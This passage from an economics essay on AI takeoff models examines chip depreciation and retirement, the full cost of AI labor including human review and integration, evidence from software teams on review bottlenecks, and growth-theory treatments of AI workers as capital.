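GATE ignores this last loss. It treats all training as one continuous run, so compute spent on training years ago counts in full towards today's largest run. The paper defends this by arguing that training budgets grow so fast that recent training makes up most of the total. If the total triples each year, two thirds of it comes from the last 12 months. If it grew by only 30% a year, the last 12 months would supply 23%, and GATE would count a lot of old training that developers may have thrown away when they started a new model from scratch.

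### Why better software helps old chips and better hardware doesn't

GATE's equation for the physical stock of compute gives its yearly change as

I × H − δ × Q

where Q is the stock in FLOP/year, I is spending on new chips after adjustment costs, H is the FLOP/year that a dollar buys, and δ is the depreciation rate. An increase in H means that the next purchase provides more compute. It does nothing for the chips already in Q.

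For effective compute, C, the yearly change is

g × C − δ × C + I × H × S

where S is software efficiency and g is its growth rate. The first term applies to the whole stock, so a better algorithm raises the output of every chip, whatever its age.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips now and again in each of the next two years. New chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, the rate that Epoch AI measured, while 5% of the chips fail each year. Software efficiency doubles every year, which is roughly GATE's starting rate. At the time of the third purchase, the company has these three vintages of chip:

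| Time of purchase | FLOP/year when new | FLOP/year still working | Effective FLOP/year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.0e29 | 0.9e29 | 3.6e29 |
| After one year | 1.5e29 | 1.4e29 | 5.7e29 |
| After two years | 2.2e29 | 2.2e29 | 8.9e29 |

The oldest chips do 3.6 times as much effective computing as when they were new, even though nearly a tenth of them have failed. With GATE's 30% loss, they would still do about twice as much.

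In practice, new software doesn't help every generation of chips equally. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that large mixture-of-experts models run best on racks of Nvidia's recent GB300s, while older H100s can still be the best value for training. GATE's equation therefore somewhat overstates how much old chips gain from new software when the newest models suit newer hardware.

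### Where the 30% comes from

GATE's main text attributes its depreciation rate to failures and obsolescence, but its appendix derives the number from failures alone. The appendix cites a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. According to GATE, the GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before they failed. Dividing 1 by 2.8 gives a failure rate of 0.36 a year, which GATE states as 0.3. The lower figure suits a model with yearly steps, because a constant rate of 0.36 removes 30% of the chips over a year.

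However, Titan had an unusual wave of GPU failures that began in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* attributes most of them to a manufacturing defect. Silver sulfide formed on an unsuitable resistor and broke the circuit, and the laboratory then had to replace the GPU. This could happen even to an idle GPU, as long as it had power. Failures caused by a faulty component on circuit boards from 2012 are weak evidence about how long an H100 will last.

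Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at Titan's survival curves instead of the average. Titan's GPUs sat in stacked cages, with cold air entering at the bottom. In the lowest and coolest cages, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, over 90% of those in the best positions still worked, and over 60% of those in the worst. GPUs in the higher cages did worse, so these figures reflect good cooling rather than Titan's average. GATE's rate would leave 34% after three years and 12% after six.

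GATE also states that GPUs installed in Titan as replacements in 2017 often lasted more than three years, which can't be right because Oak Ridge shut Titan down in August 2019. Those GPUs had short recorded lives because the machine closed. Counting them as failures when calculating an average lifetime would make GPUs look much less durable than they were.

### Permanent failures and repairs

Shine's *AI's US$400b problem* reports that a Meta study of its Llama model found an annual failure rate of 9%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, which add up to between 24% and 60% a year. The IBM rates are weaker support for GATE than they seem, because many of the failures only required a repair by the supplier, and repaired hardware goes back to work.

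*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Automatic recovery handled most of these well, and the job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

A takeoff model should treat repairable failures as a reduction in the share of chips working at any moment. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity, based on two and a half years of error records from a system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. A company with 20% more chips than it needs has about 83% of them doing useful work. In the example, this lowers the workforce under the brain anchor from 3.2 million to about 2.7 million. The reduction doesn't compound, whereas a permanent loss of 20% a year would leave about a third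 of the chips after five years.

Some commentators argue that AI work wears out chips much faster. TrendForce reported a claim, attributed to an architect at Alphabet, that data-centre GPUs last one to two years, or three at most, but cautioned that the claim needed confirmation. Goedecke traces it to an anonymous investor's post that quotes an anonymous source, apparently from a paid interview.

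Companies that operate chips describe much longer lives. Goedecke cites Google's statement that it had eight-year-old chips running at full utilisation, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* points out that Microsoft's cloud service kept several types of GPU for seven to nine years after their launch. Many of those chips were probably younger, since Microsoft could have bought them years after launch, and cloud companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable. Still, these accounts are hard to reconcile with a permanent loss of 30% a year. A rate between 2% and 9% fits the evidence better, and the calculations below use 5%.

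How much depreciation reduces the AI workforce depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. If additions grow at a steady rate *g* and the stock depreciates at rate δ, the stock settles at 1/(*g* + δ) times the compute added each year. When the stock triples every year, *g* is 1.1 as a continuous rate, and lowering δ from 30% to 5% makes the stock only 22% larger. The same change makes the stock 1.7 times as large with growth of 30% a year, and six times as large with no growth. GATE's high depreciation rate therefore has little effect on the AI workforce during a boom but reduces it substantially once growth slows.

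### Counting obsolescence twice

If performance per dollar rises by 49% in a year, a buyer at the end of that year can replace the 1e29 FLOP/year in the example for $67 billion. The original chips should then also be worth about $67 billion, a third less than their purchase price, even though they still provide the same computing power.

A modeller can represent this correctly in units of compute or in dollars. In units of compute, the old chips still supply 1e29 FLOP/year, less any failures, and each new dollar buys 49% more. In dollars, the value of the old chips falls to $67 billion, which still converts to 1e29 FLOP/year at the new rate of 1.49e18 FLOP/year per dollar.

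A model double-counts obsolescence if it cuts the old chips' FLOP by a third and also lets each new dollar buy more FLOP. Under the brain anchor, this mistake would remove about a million workers whose chips still run as well as ever. Obsolescence only means that new chips provide more FLOP per dollar, which is already included in their price in the model.

In GATE, hardware per dollar initially improves by 27.5% a year. If the model's 30% depreciation rate also covered obsolescence, as the main text states, GATE would count this improvement twice. It doesn't, because the 30% rate is based only on hardware failures, though it is too high for failures alone. But a user who believed the main text might defend the high rate, or raise it, because chips are improving quickly.

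Owners sometimes unplug chips that still work, and a model should remove that compute from the stock. The timing depends on what the chips cost to run and what their work is worth, so a fixed yearly rate predicts it poorly.

### The yearly cost of a chip and when to retire it

The yearly cost of owning and running a chip extends Hanson's formula to include failures and power:

price × (interest + physical loss + price decline) + power

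The next table applies it to an H100 that costs $30,000. A 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar means the price of a given amount of computing falls about 33% a year. Power for the chip and its cooling costs about $1,200 a year, as in the last section.

| Part of the cost | Rate | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 5% | 1,500 |
| Physical loss | 5% | 1,500 |
| Price decline | 33% | 9,900 |
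| Power | – | 1,200 |
| Total | – | 14,100 |

This is about $1.60 an hour if the chip runs all year, before the cost of servers, buildings and staff. If each AI worker needs one H100, as the brain anchor implies at the chip's rated speed, the yearly total is also the yearly cost of one worker. Replacing the 5% physical loss with GATE's 30% would raise that total to $21,600.

Price decline is the largest part of the cost and the hardest to forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a new H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, only about 7% a year, even as other chips became much better value. If the buyer in the table expected such a slow decline, the yearly cost would be $6,300.

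The formula uses the chip's current value, so the chip's yearly cost falls as it ages. After losing 33% of its value each year for three years, the H100 in the table is worth about $9,100 and costs $5,100 a year to own and run. Power has risen from 9% of that yearly cost to almost a quarter.

A chip is worth running as long as its work earns more than the cost of power, cooling and maintenance. The purchase price shouldn't affect the decision to retire it, because the owner has already spent that money. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies this rule to argue that an H100 becomes almost worthless when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output can earn. On the figures above, that happens when its rent falls to about 14 cents an hour. An H100 that rented for $2.35 an hour would reach that point after seven years if its rent fell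 by 33% a year. Maintenance and staff costs would bring the date forward.

Falling token prices don't necessarily hasten retirement, because the same software that makes tokens cheaper often lets an old chip produce more of them.

A shortage of power can lead owners to retire chips much earlier. According to Goedecke, Nvidia's B100 is supposed to use twice as much power as an A100 and do five times as much work. Replacing two A100s with one B100 would then add the work of three A100s without using more power. This is worthwhile if the extra work earns more than the yearly cost of buying the B100, even if the old chips are still profitable. A company with spare power can keep all three chips. Old chips should therefore have shorter lives in a takeoff model with a limit on electricity than in one without.

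### Company accounts and expert estimates

When a company buys chips, it spreads their price over an assumed useful life in its accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon extended this period for its servers from three years to four in January 2020. Large cloud companies now generally assume five or six years for Nvidia GPUs, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some AI hardware from six years to five because technology was developing faster.

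These choices change reported profit but not the number of working chips. Spread evenly, the example's $100 billion costs $16.7 billion a year over six years or $33.3 billion a year over three. If a modeller took the depreciation rate from company accounts, the modelled AI workforce would shrink faster whenever an accountant chose a shorter useful life.

The investor Michael Burry argues that the realistic useful life of AI chips is two to three years. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* also argues that the companies' assumptions are too generous, partly because Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the H100. Nvidia defends estimates of four to six years, and the research firm Alpine Macro thinks the fears are exaggerated.

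Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of a chip's life. One expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expects AI chips to break down after five to ten years but to remain economically useful for only three to five. Another, David Bader, estimates that GPUs can be used to train models for 18 to 24 months and then to run them for about five more years. Epoch AI measures a chip's "frontier lifespan", which ends when developers publish the last model trained on that chip to rank among the ten largest models at the time. A chip can still run AI workers for years after that, so a takeoff model needs the longer lifetime that includes those years.

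### What older chips earn and sell for

Rental prices are a better check on these estimates than accounting rules, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip's work. After H100 rental prices fell in 2024, Latent Space's *$2 H100s* calculated that a new H100 server would lose money over five years if it earned less than $1.65 an hour. By October 2025, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour.

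In December 2025, Princeton CITP argued that the rental and resale markets couldn't support chip lives of five to six years. Buyers of used H100s need power, cooling and expertise, so they are largely the same companies that would want to sell them. The conclusion seemed reasonable given rents at the time, but demand then rose sharply. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract had reached $2.35 an hour by March 2026, almost 40% above its low. Some customers were renewing contracts from two or three years earlier at the original rate, and others were signing contracts to keep their H100s until 2028.

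A chip that earns as much as it did three years ago hasn't reached the end of its economic life. But the higher rents came from a shortage, which could end. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals and sells data about them, so it has a financial interest in the market. Tunguz, an investor, takes the gap between rents for Nvidia's newer B200 and its older H200 as a sign that chips are still becoming obsolete. The gap collapsed in late 2025 but had returned to about $1.80 an hour by spring 2026, close to its level when the B200 was new. Rents for old chips can therefore rise and still fall further behind rents for new ones.

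Blockworks cites an estimate that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation in the companies' accounts. This suggests that revenue covers the assumed loss of value, but the remaining $4 billion has to pay for power, staff and interest.

Resale prices are less informative. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists new prices of $10,000 to $12,000 for one version of the A100. Refurbished ones cost about $7,800 from specialist sellers, while a Reddit commenter reported seeing used ones for $2,000 to $4,000. A used A100 therefore costs 22% to 83% less than a new one, depending on which prices are typical. These are asking prices for chips of unknown age and condition, so modellers can't calculate a yearly rate of price decline from them.

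### The growth threshold with losses

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI labor and other capital both depreciate at much less than 30% a year, so their threshold leaves depreciation out. If AI labor does wear out at a rate δ, investment has to replace the workers lost as well as add new ones. In steady growth at rate *g*, spending on AI each year must equal

c × (g + δ) × L

where c is the cost of one worker and L is AI labor, which makes up almost all labor in the long run. With *g* and δ both at 30%, the economy has to buy 60% of its AI workforce every year instead of 30%. It can do this with the same spending only if each worker costs half as much. The threshold for 30% growth therefore changes from s^(10/7) × $150,000 to

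c ≤ s^(10/7) × $75,000

where s is the saving rate. At $15,000 per worker, s^(10/7) must now be at least 0.2 instead of 0.1, so the required saving rate rises from about 20% to 32%.

Lower failure rates have a much smaller effect. The table keeps the cost at $15,000 per worker and assumes that other capital lasts forever.

| AI labor lost each year | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | Growth at a 20% saving rate |
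|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 22% | 27% |
| 9% | 24% | 24% |
| 30% | 32% | 13% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplification is therefore reasonable if chips fail at the rates that recent evidence suggests. With GATE's rate, the same economy would grow less than half as fast. If other capital also depreciated at GATE's 6.5%, the required saving rate in the last row would rise to 34%.

Losses matter more when workers are expensive. With the brain anchor and GATE's chip price, a worker costs about $32,000, and growth of 30% requires a saving rate of 34% even without losses. The required rate rises to 38% if 5% of AI labor disappears each year and to 55% if 30% does.

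The threshold assumes that chip prices stay constant, so obsolescence doesn't belong in δ here either. Raising δ to account for better chips would make the economy replace old chips faster without making new ones cheaper. To include hardware progress, the modeller should instead let c fall over time, which makes rapid growth easier to sustain.

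## Adding the costs of integration, supervision and moving workers

So far, the cost of an AI worker has covered chips, power and wear. A company that uses AI also pays people to fit it into existing work, check its output and deal with its mistakes. The workers AI replaces need time to find something else to do. Davidson's model and GATE leave out most of these costs.

### What Davidson's "readily" condition covers

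Davidson's "readily" condition requires workflow changes to be profitable and possible within a year, so it excludes an AI that could do a task only after a company spent three years rebuilding its systems. The condition makes takeoff faster because it brings the 20% milestone closer to full automation. An AI that can do only part of a job often needs people to redesign the rest of the job around it, so it has to be fairly capable before a year is enough, while an AI that can do the whole job needs less redesign. Davidson therefore uses a smaller gap in training compute between the 20% milestone and full automation.

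The condition describes what organisations could do, but in the simulation, they do it immediately, so AI starts adding to output and research as soon as it can readily automate a task. Real companies would take longer, so AI would speed up chip design and software research later than in the model, and full automation would also come later. In the median simulation, world output is doubling about every eight months by the year before full automation. Davidson warns that growth rates like this are probably too high because the model has no deployment lag.

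Lags can also make AI's effects on the economy more sudden. Suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks takes three years to spread, while AI that can do everything takes one year because it does much of the installation itself. If developers create the two systems three years apart, companies finish adopting them only one year apart. Takeoff would therefore be faster when measured by AI's actual use than by Davidson's measure, although it would start and end later.

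Davidson expects short lags in AI research and chip production because they don't deal with the public, so they face less regulation and customer resistance. To allow for lags and other work that the model omits, such as gathering data, Davidson makes takeoff about 30% longer. Davidson also adds about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff takes less than a year, mainly in case AI's abilities jump suddenly. The two adjustments nearly cancel out at the median, which rises from 2.9 years to 3, but the 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20.

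### Moving displaced workers

When AI takes over a task in Davidson's model, the people who did it immediately move to the remaining tasks. *GATE* makes the same assumption by default and calls it "relatively aggressive". Users can instead choose a setting in which nobody ever moves to another task, which the paper calls "extremely conservative". Neither setting includes time for retraining, looking for work or moving to another region.

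The difference between the two settings depends on how much AI has automated. The table gives output as a multiple of its original level, assuming unlimited AI labor on automated tasks and an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, Davidson's value.

| Share of tasks automated | Everyone moves at once | Nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | 64 | 16 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 |

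The two columns differ by the earlier factor of 1/(1−*x*), where *x* is the share of tasks automated. This factor is the same for any elasticity below 1. If AI is so scarce that it only matches the output of the people it replaces, automation doesn't raise total output when those people stop working.

*GATE* states that reallocating workers typically has only modest effects on the path of output growth. That is reasonable over a whole takeoff, since the difference disappears once AI can do every task. But halfway through, output is twice as high if workers can move instantly as it is if they can't move at all. An economy growing by 20% a year needs almost four years to make up that difference.

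When AI labor is abundant, a modeller can easily add cases where only some displaced workers move to new roles, because output is then proportional to the number of people on each remaining task. If half of tasks are automated and half of the displaced workers move, output is 6 times its original level, midway between 4 times if none move and 8 times if all do.

Instant movement also requires many job changes. If workers always spread evenly over the remaining tasks, the average person loses their task about twice as automation rises from 20% to 90% (the natural log of 0.8/0.1 is 2.1). In a three-year takeoff, people would have to learn new work roughly every year and a half. Moving them directly to the tasks that AI will automate last would reduce the number of changes, but would require knowing which tasks those are.

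Davidson points out that delays in moving workers matter less when AI takes over only part of a job. A programmer who no longer has to write tests can spend more time on design, but a truck driver whose whole job disappears may need a new occupation. If AI replaces parts of AI researchers' jobs, they can quickly do more of the rest, so assuming that workers move instantly is much more reasonable for a laboratory than for the whole economy.

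### The full cost of an hour of AI work

Takeoff models usually compare the cost of compute with a wage. A more complete estimate for an amount of work that would take a person an hour is

compute + (review time × wage) + (error rate × cost of an error) + (set-up cost / hours of work)

The error rate should include only mistakes beyond those a person would have made. The last term is the installation cost divided by all the work the system does before the company has to replace it.

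Suppose an hour of AI work uses $1 of compute and needs 0.1 hours of review by someone who earns $50 an hour. The total is $6, leaving out the costs of integration and moving workers. Halving the cost of compute would save 50 cents, or 8%, and making compute free would save 17%. Halving the review time would save $2.50, or 42%.

If the cost of compute for a given task falls by two-thirds each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, compute that costs $1 today will cost 11 cents after two years. A model that counts only compute would show the cost of AI labor falling by 89%, but the total cost would fall by only 15%, from $6 to $5.11.

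Suppose that one hour of AI work in every hundred contains a mistake that costs $100 to fix. This adds $1 to the average cost of an hour. If installing the system costs $100,000 and it does 50,000 hours of work, installation adds another $2 per hour. The total is $9 per hour, still far below the $50 wage.

The set-up cost matters much more to a small employer. Excluding set-up, each hour of AI work costs $7 and saves $43, so the company recovers its $100,000 after about 2,300 hours. An office with ten people doing this work full-time would recover the cost in about six weeks. A business that needs only 200 hours of it a year would take nearly 12 years and probably won't automate it. Whether automating a task is "profitable" in Davidson's sense depends on both the AI and how much of the task each employer has. Suppliers can reduce this problem by selling the same installed system to many small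 firms.

A company can also save money by reviewing less. Dropping review saves $5 an hour in this example, which is worthwhile if the rate of $100 mistakes rises by less than five percentage points. If a mistake costs $10,000, the rate can rise by only 0.05 percentage points. Human review should therefore last longest where mistakes are expensive, even if the AI is equally accurate everywhere.

Earlier technologies had similar costs. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that time lags and the need for complementary investments, such as new equipment and training, slowed the productivity gains from those technologies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) finds that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly over how many tasks it affects, how widely firms adopt it and how much they invest alongside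 it. The lack of a clear effect in national statistics could mean that the gains will be small or that companies are still reorganising.

### How review limits the number of AI workers

Review also limits how many AI workers a company can use, as in the earlier example of an office that has to check every AI draft. If each hour of AI work takes *h* hours to review, and the staff have H hours available for review, they can use at most H/*h* hours of AI work. GATE's conversion then becomes

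N = min(C/R, H/h)

where C/R is the number of workers the chips can run and both limits cover the same period. At *h* = 0.1, a hundred people who do nothing but review can keep up with a thousand AI workers on the same schedule.

The $100 billion purchase in the example can run 3.2 million workers under the brain anchor. If they work around the clock all year, they produce 28 billion hours of work, and reviewing a tenth of those hours takes 1.4 million full-time people. At the same rate, the 160 million workers under the token method would need 70 million reviewers, about two fifths of the American workforce.

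*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) includes the same limit in a model of software production. Usable AI output is the smaller of what the AI produces and what the developer has time to review. The limit disappears when output needs no review, which the paper calls full automation. By that definition, much of what takeoff models count as automated is only partly automated today.

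### A company that doubled its output

Software teams provide some of the best evidence on review because they record who wrote, checked and approved each change. A developer usually submits new code as a "pull request", a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before they merge it into the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group.

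Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, just inside Davidson's one-year limit. AI caused only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%, with a small part of that gain coming when developers first started using it and the rest building up as they used it more.

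The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures imply that the number of changes with a written human review rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The company did face a limit on careful review, but it got around that limit by accepting more code without careful review.

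So far, this doesn't seem to have caused obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company reduced the review costs in the cost formula, but nobody yet knows how much it added to the cost of errors.

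The study also shows that compute is still cheap compared with people. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If AI produced all of the additional pull requests, each cost about $45 in tokens, the same as 22 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, so a longer review would cost more than the compute.

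Integration seems to have been harder in old code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the only reason. Because the company had generous budgets and an unusually strong commitment to AI, He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

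Other evidence also points to a shortage of review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a software company, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time on review, but completed only 21% more tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,100 public AI repositories. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use had a human reviewer other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the study weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for much of it.

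### From writing code to releasing software

More code is useful only if it leads to better or more widely used software. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table gives their estimates for developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

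| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work needed at the later stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, which is much lower than Davidson's two thirds, extra code does very little to make up for a shortage of people to handle it.

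In their model, if one stage's output becomes unlimited while human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in the earlier one. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output at the next stage by only 26%. With Davidson's elasticity, it would quadruple.

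Using 0.25 in Davidson's example of half the tasks automated lowers the maximum increase in output from eightfold to about 2.5-fold. But 0.25 isn't a direct substitute for Davidson's elasticity, because it describes successive steps in making software, soon after new tools arrived, while Davidson's applies to tasks across an economy. Companies may also find ways to reorganise their later stages, which would raise the long-run elasticity.

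Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps increased, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise. Some of the new apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users. Faster review wouldn't solve either problem. A model that converts AI labor directly into valuable output would leave out these limits even if it included every reviewer.

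### Two rewrites with very little human labor

Two large programming projects show how little supervision AI can need under good conditions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year, but one engineer supervising Claude finished in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

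Sumner didn't read every line. At least two other agents checked each coding agent's work for mistakes, seeing only the proposed change and assuming it was wrong. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks, which worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days, but at first none of it compiled. Most of the 11 days therefore went to making the program work.

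Willison (2026) reports that the computation would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. If Sumner worked ten hours a day and his time was worth $120 an hour, supervision cost about $13,000. Compute would then have been 93% of the total, and halving its price would have saved 46%, compared with 8% in the earlier example.

If the team Sumner had in mind was four engineers working 2,000 hours each, the project needed only 0.014 hours of supervision per hour of work replaced, so one supervisor could oversee about 73 AI workers. The supervision figure leaves out the time Bun's developers had already spent writing the test suite over the years, which the cost formula counts as part of the set-up cost.

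GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot coding agent took longer. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a project of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of code in 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks. GitHub used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

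*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the project to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. At $120 an hour, one engineer's time for 14.5 weeks would cost another $70,000, not counting anyone else who reviewed the code. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Reading all of them closely, at an illustrative 400 lines an hour, would have taken 2,000 hours and cost $240,000, twice the token bill.

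Both projects had an existing program to copy, so agents could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. Someone designing a new product, or advising a client in a lawsuit, has no such reference to check against. These rewrites are good evidence that *h* can be very small when a computer can check whether the work is correct, but they provide little evidence about other jobs.

### If AI takes over review and integration

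One could object that reviewing code and installing software are also cognitive tasks. If AI can do every cognitive task, it can check its own work and integrate itself into a company's systems, so the human labour needed for these tasks should shrink towards zero. Davidson similarly suggests that better AI could shorten deployment delays.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers used AI to understand code changes they were reviewing. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments with a person involved, but only 13% to 23% let it generate comments on its own.

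Automated review saves human time but uses more compute. Suppose two AI reviewers check each hour of AI work, and each uses as much compute as the AI that did the work. Compute then costs $3 instead of $1. If this reduces human review from 0.1 hours to 0.02, the total cost falls from $6 to $4. The example's chips support only about 1.1 million productive workers under the brain anchor instead of 3.2 million, because two thirds of the compute goes to checking. But those workers need about 94,000 human reviewers instead of 1.4 million. A modeller who lets AI do the reviewing should therefore both lower *h* and raise R.

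An AI reviewer may also miss mistakes for the same reason the first AI made them, especially if both use the same model. And some human checks exist to make a person responsible for a decision. *GATE* mentions lawyers and judges as occupations where regulation could restrict automation. A more accurate AI wouldn't remove a legal requirement for a human check unless the law changed.

A company could test whether AI can take over human review by choosing AI-written changes at random, releasing half with only AI review, and comparing the two halves' outages and repair costs over the following year. If both halves did equally well, human review wasn't adding much. This test would be better evidence than a fall in human review, which may only mean that reviewers are overwhelmed. If AI were taking over review across the industry, releases and use of new software should start to grow as fast as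 the amount of code. If integration were getting easier, the gains in older repositories should catch up with those in newer ones, and companies should need much less than ten months to get the full benefit of a new tool.

Until such evidence appears, a takeoff model should treat review time as a separate quantity that can fall at its own rate. If a shortage of reviewers limits how many AI workers companies can use, but companies keep buying chips, many of those chips will be idle or doing less valuable work. Once AI can do the reviewing, companies could put those chips to full use within weeks, without waiting for new factories or data centres. The need for human review could therefore delay the growth of the AI workforce for years and then make it much more abrupt.

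## Judging whether AI labor can be treated as ordinary capital

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, spending $4 trillion on AI workers raises American output by about 90%, while spending it on machinery and buildings raises output by only about 1.7%. Investors pay for both out of savings, but machinery and buildings add to capital in the formula for output, while AI workers add to labor.

A modeller who adds AI chips to the stock of machinery would miss most of their effect. Hanson, Erdil and Besiroglu, and *GATE* instead count AI workers as labor in production and as capital in investment. This approach assumes that people can buy AI workers with output, own them, and keep what the workers earn. It also assumes that investors can add more of them at a steady price, and that an AI worker can replace people at a fixed rate on any automated task.

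The price is currently falling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that combined hardware and software progress cuts the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A model can easily include a falling price, as Hanson's did, provided the price falls predictably.

### The case from growth theory

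In most growth models, each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, because somebody has to operate it. Investment alone therefore can't keep an economy growing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how automation removes this limit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) Their basic model has one kind of capital, and each unit of it does as much as one worker on any automated task. Once AI can do every task, output is

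Y = A × (K + L)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers, and A is what one unit of either produces. If A is 0.5, people save 20% of output and capital depreciates by 5% a year, growth settles at 5% a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05) without any further technological progress.

Workers and machines then earn the same amount, A, and this can happen before AI can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital can do ten times as much work as the human workforce. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, because people are scarce on the tasks that remain. Soon afterwards, wages fall by about 85%. Once machines can do 91% of tasks (10/11), there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines for the same pay.

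*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labor as functioning like labor in production but accumulating like capital. Its model has separate stocks of physical capital and artificial labor, each with its own depreciation rate. Human and artificial labor are imperfect substitutes, and physical capital works with the combination of the two.

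Edhan and Hellman ask when automation can pay for itself. "Breakaway" occurs when the owners of capital and AI save enough to maintain both and automate further, without any savings from wages. Suppose output is $100 billion a year, of which capital earns $30 billion and human and AI labor share $70 billion. Replacing worn-out physical capital costs $15 billion a year, and automating further costs $3 billion. The AI stock is worth $40 billion and loses 5% of its value a year, so maintaining it costs $2 billion. If owners save 40% of their income, they need $50 billion of income to cover these $20 billion of costs. Capital provides $30 billion, so AI has to earn the other $20 billion, or 29% of the $70 billion that goes to labor. If the AI stock lost 30% a year instead, AI would have to earn 64%.

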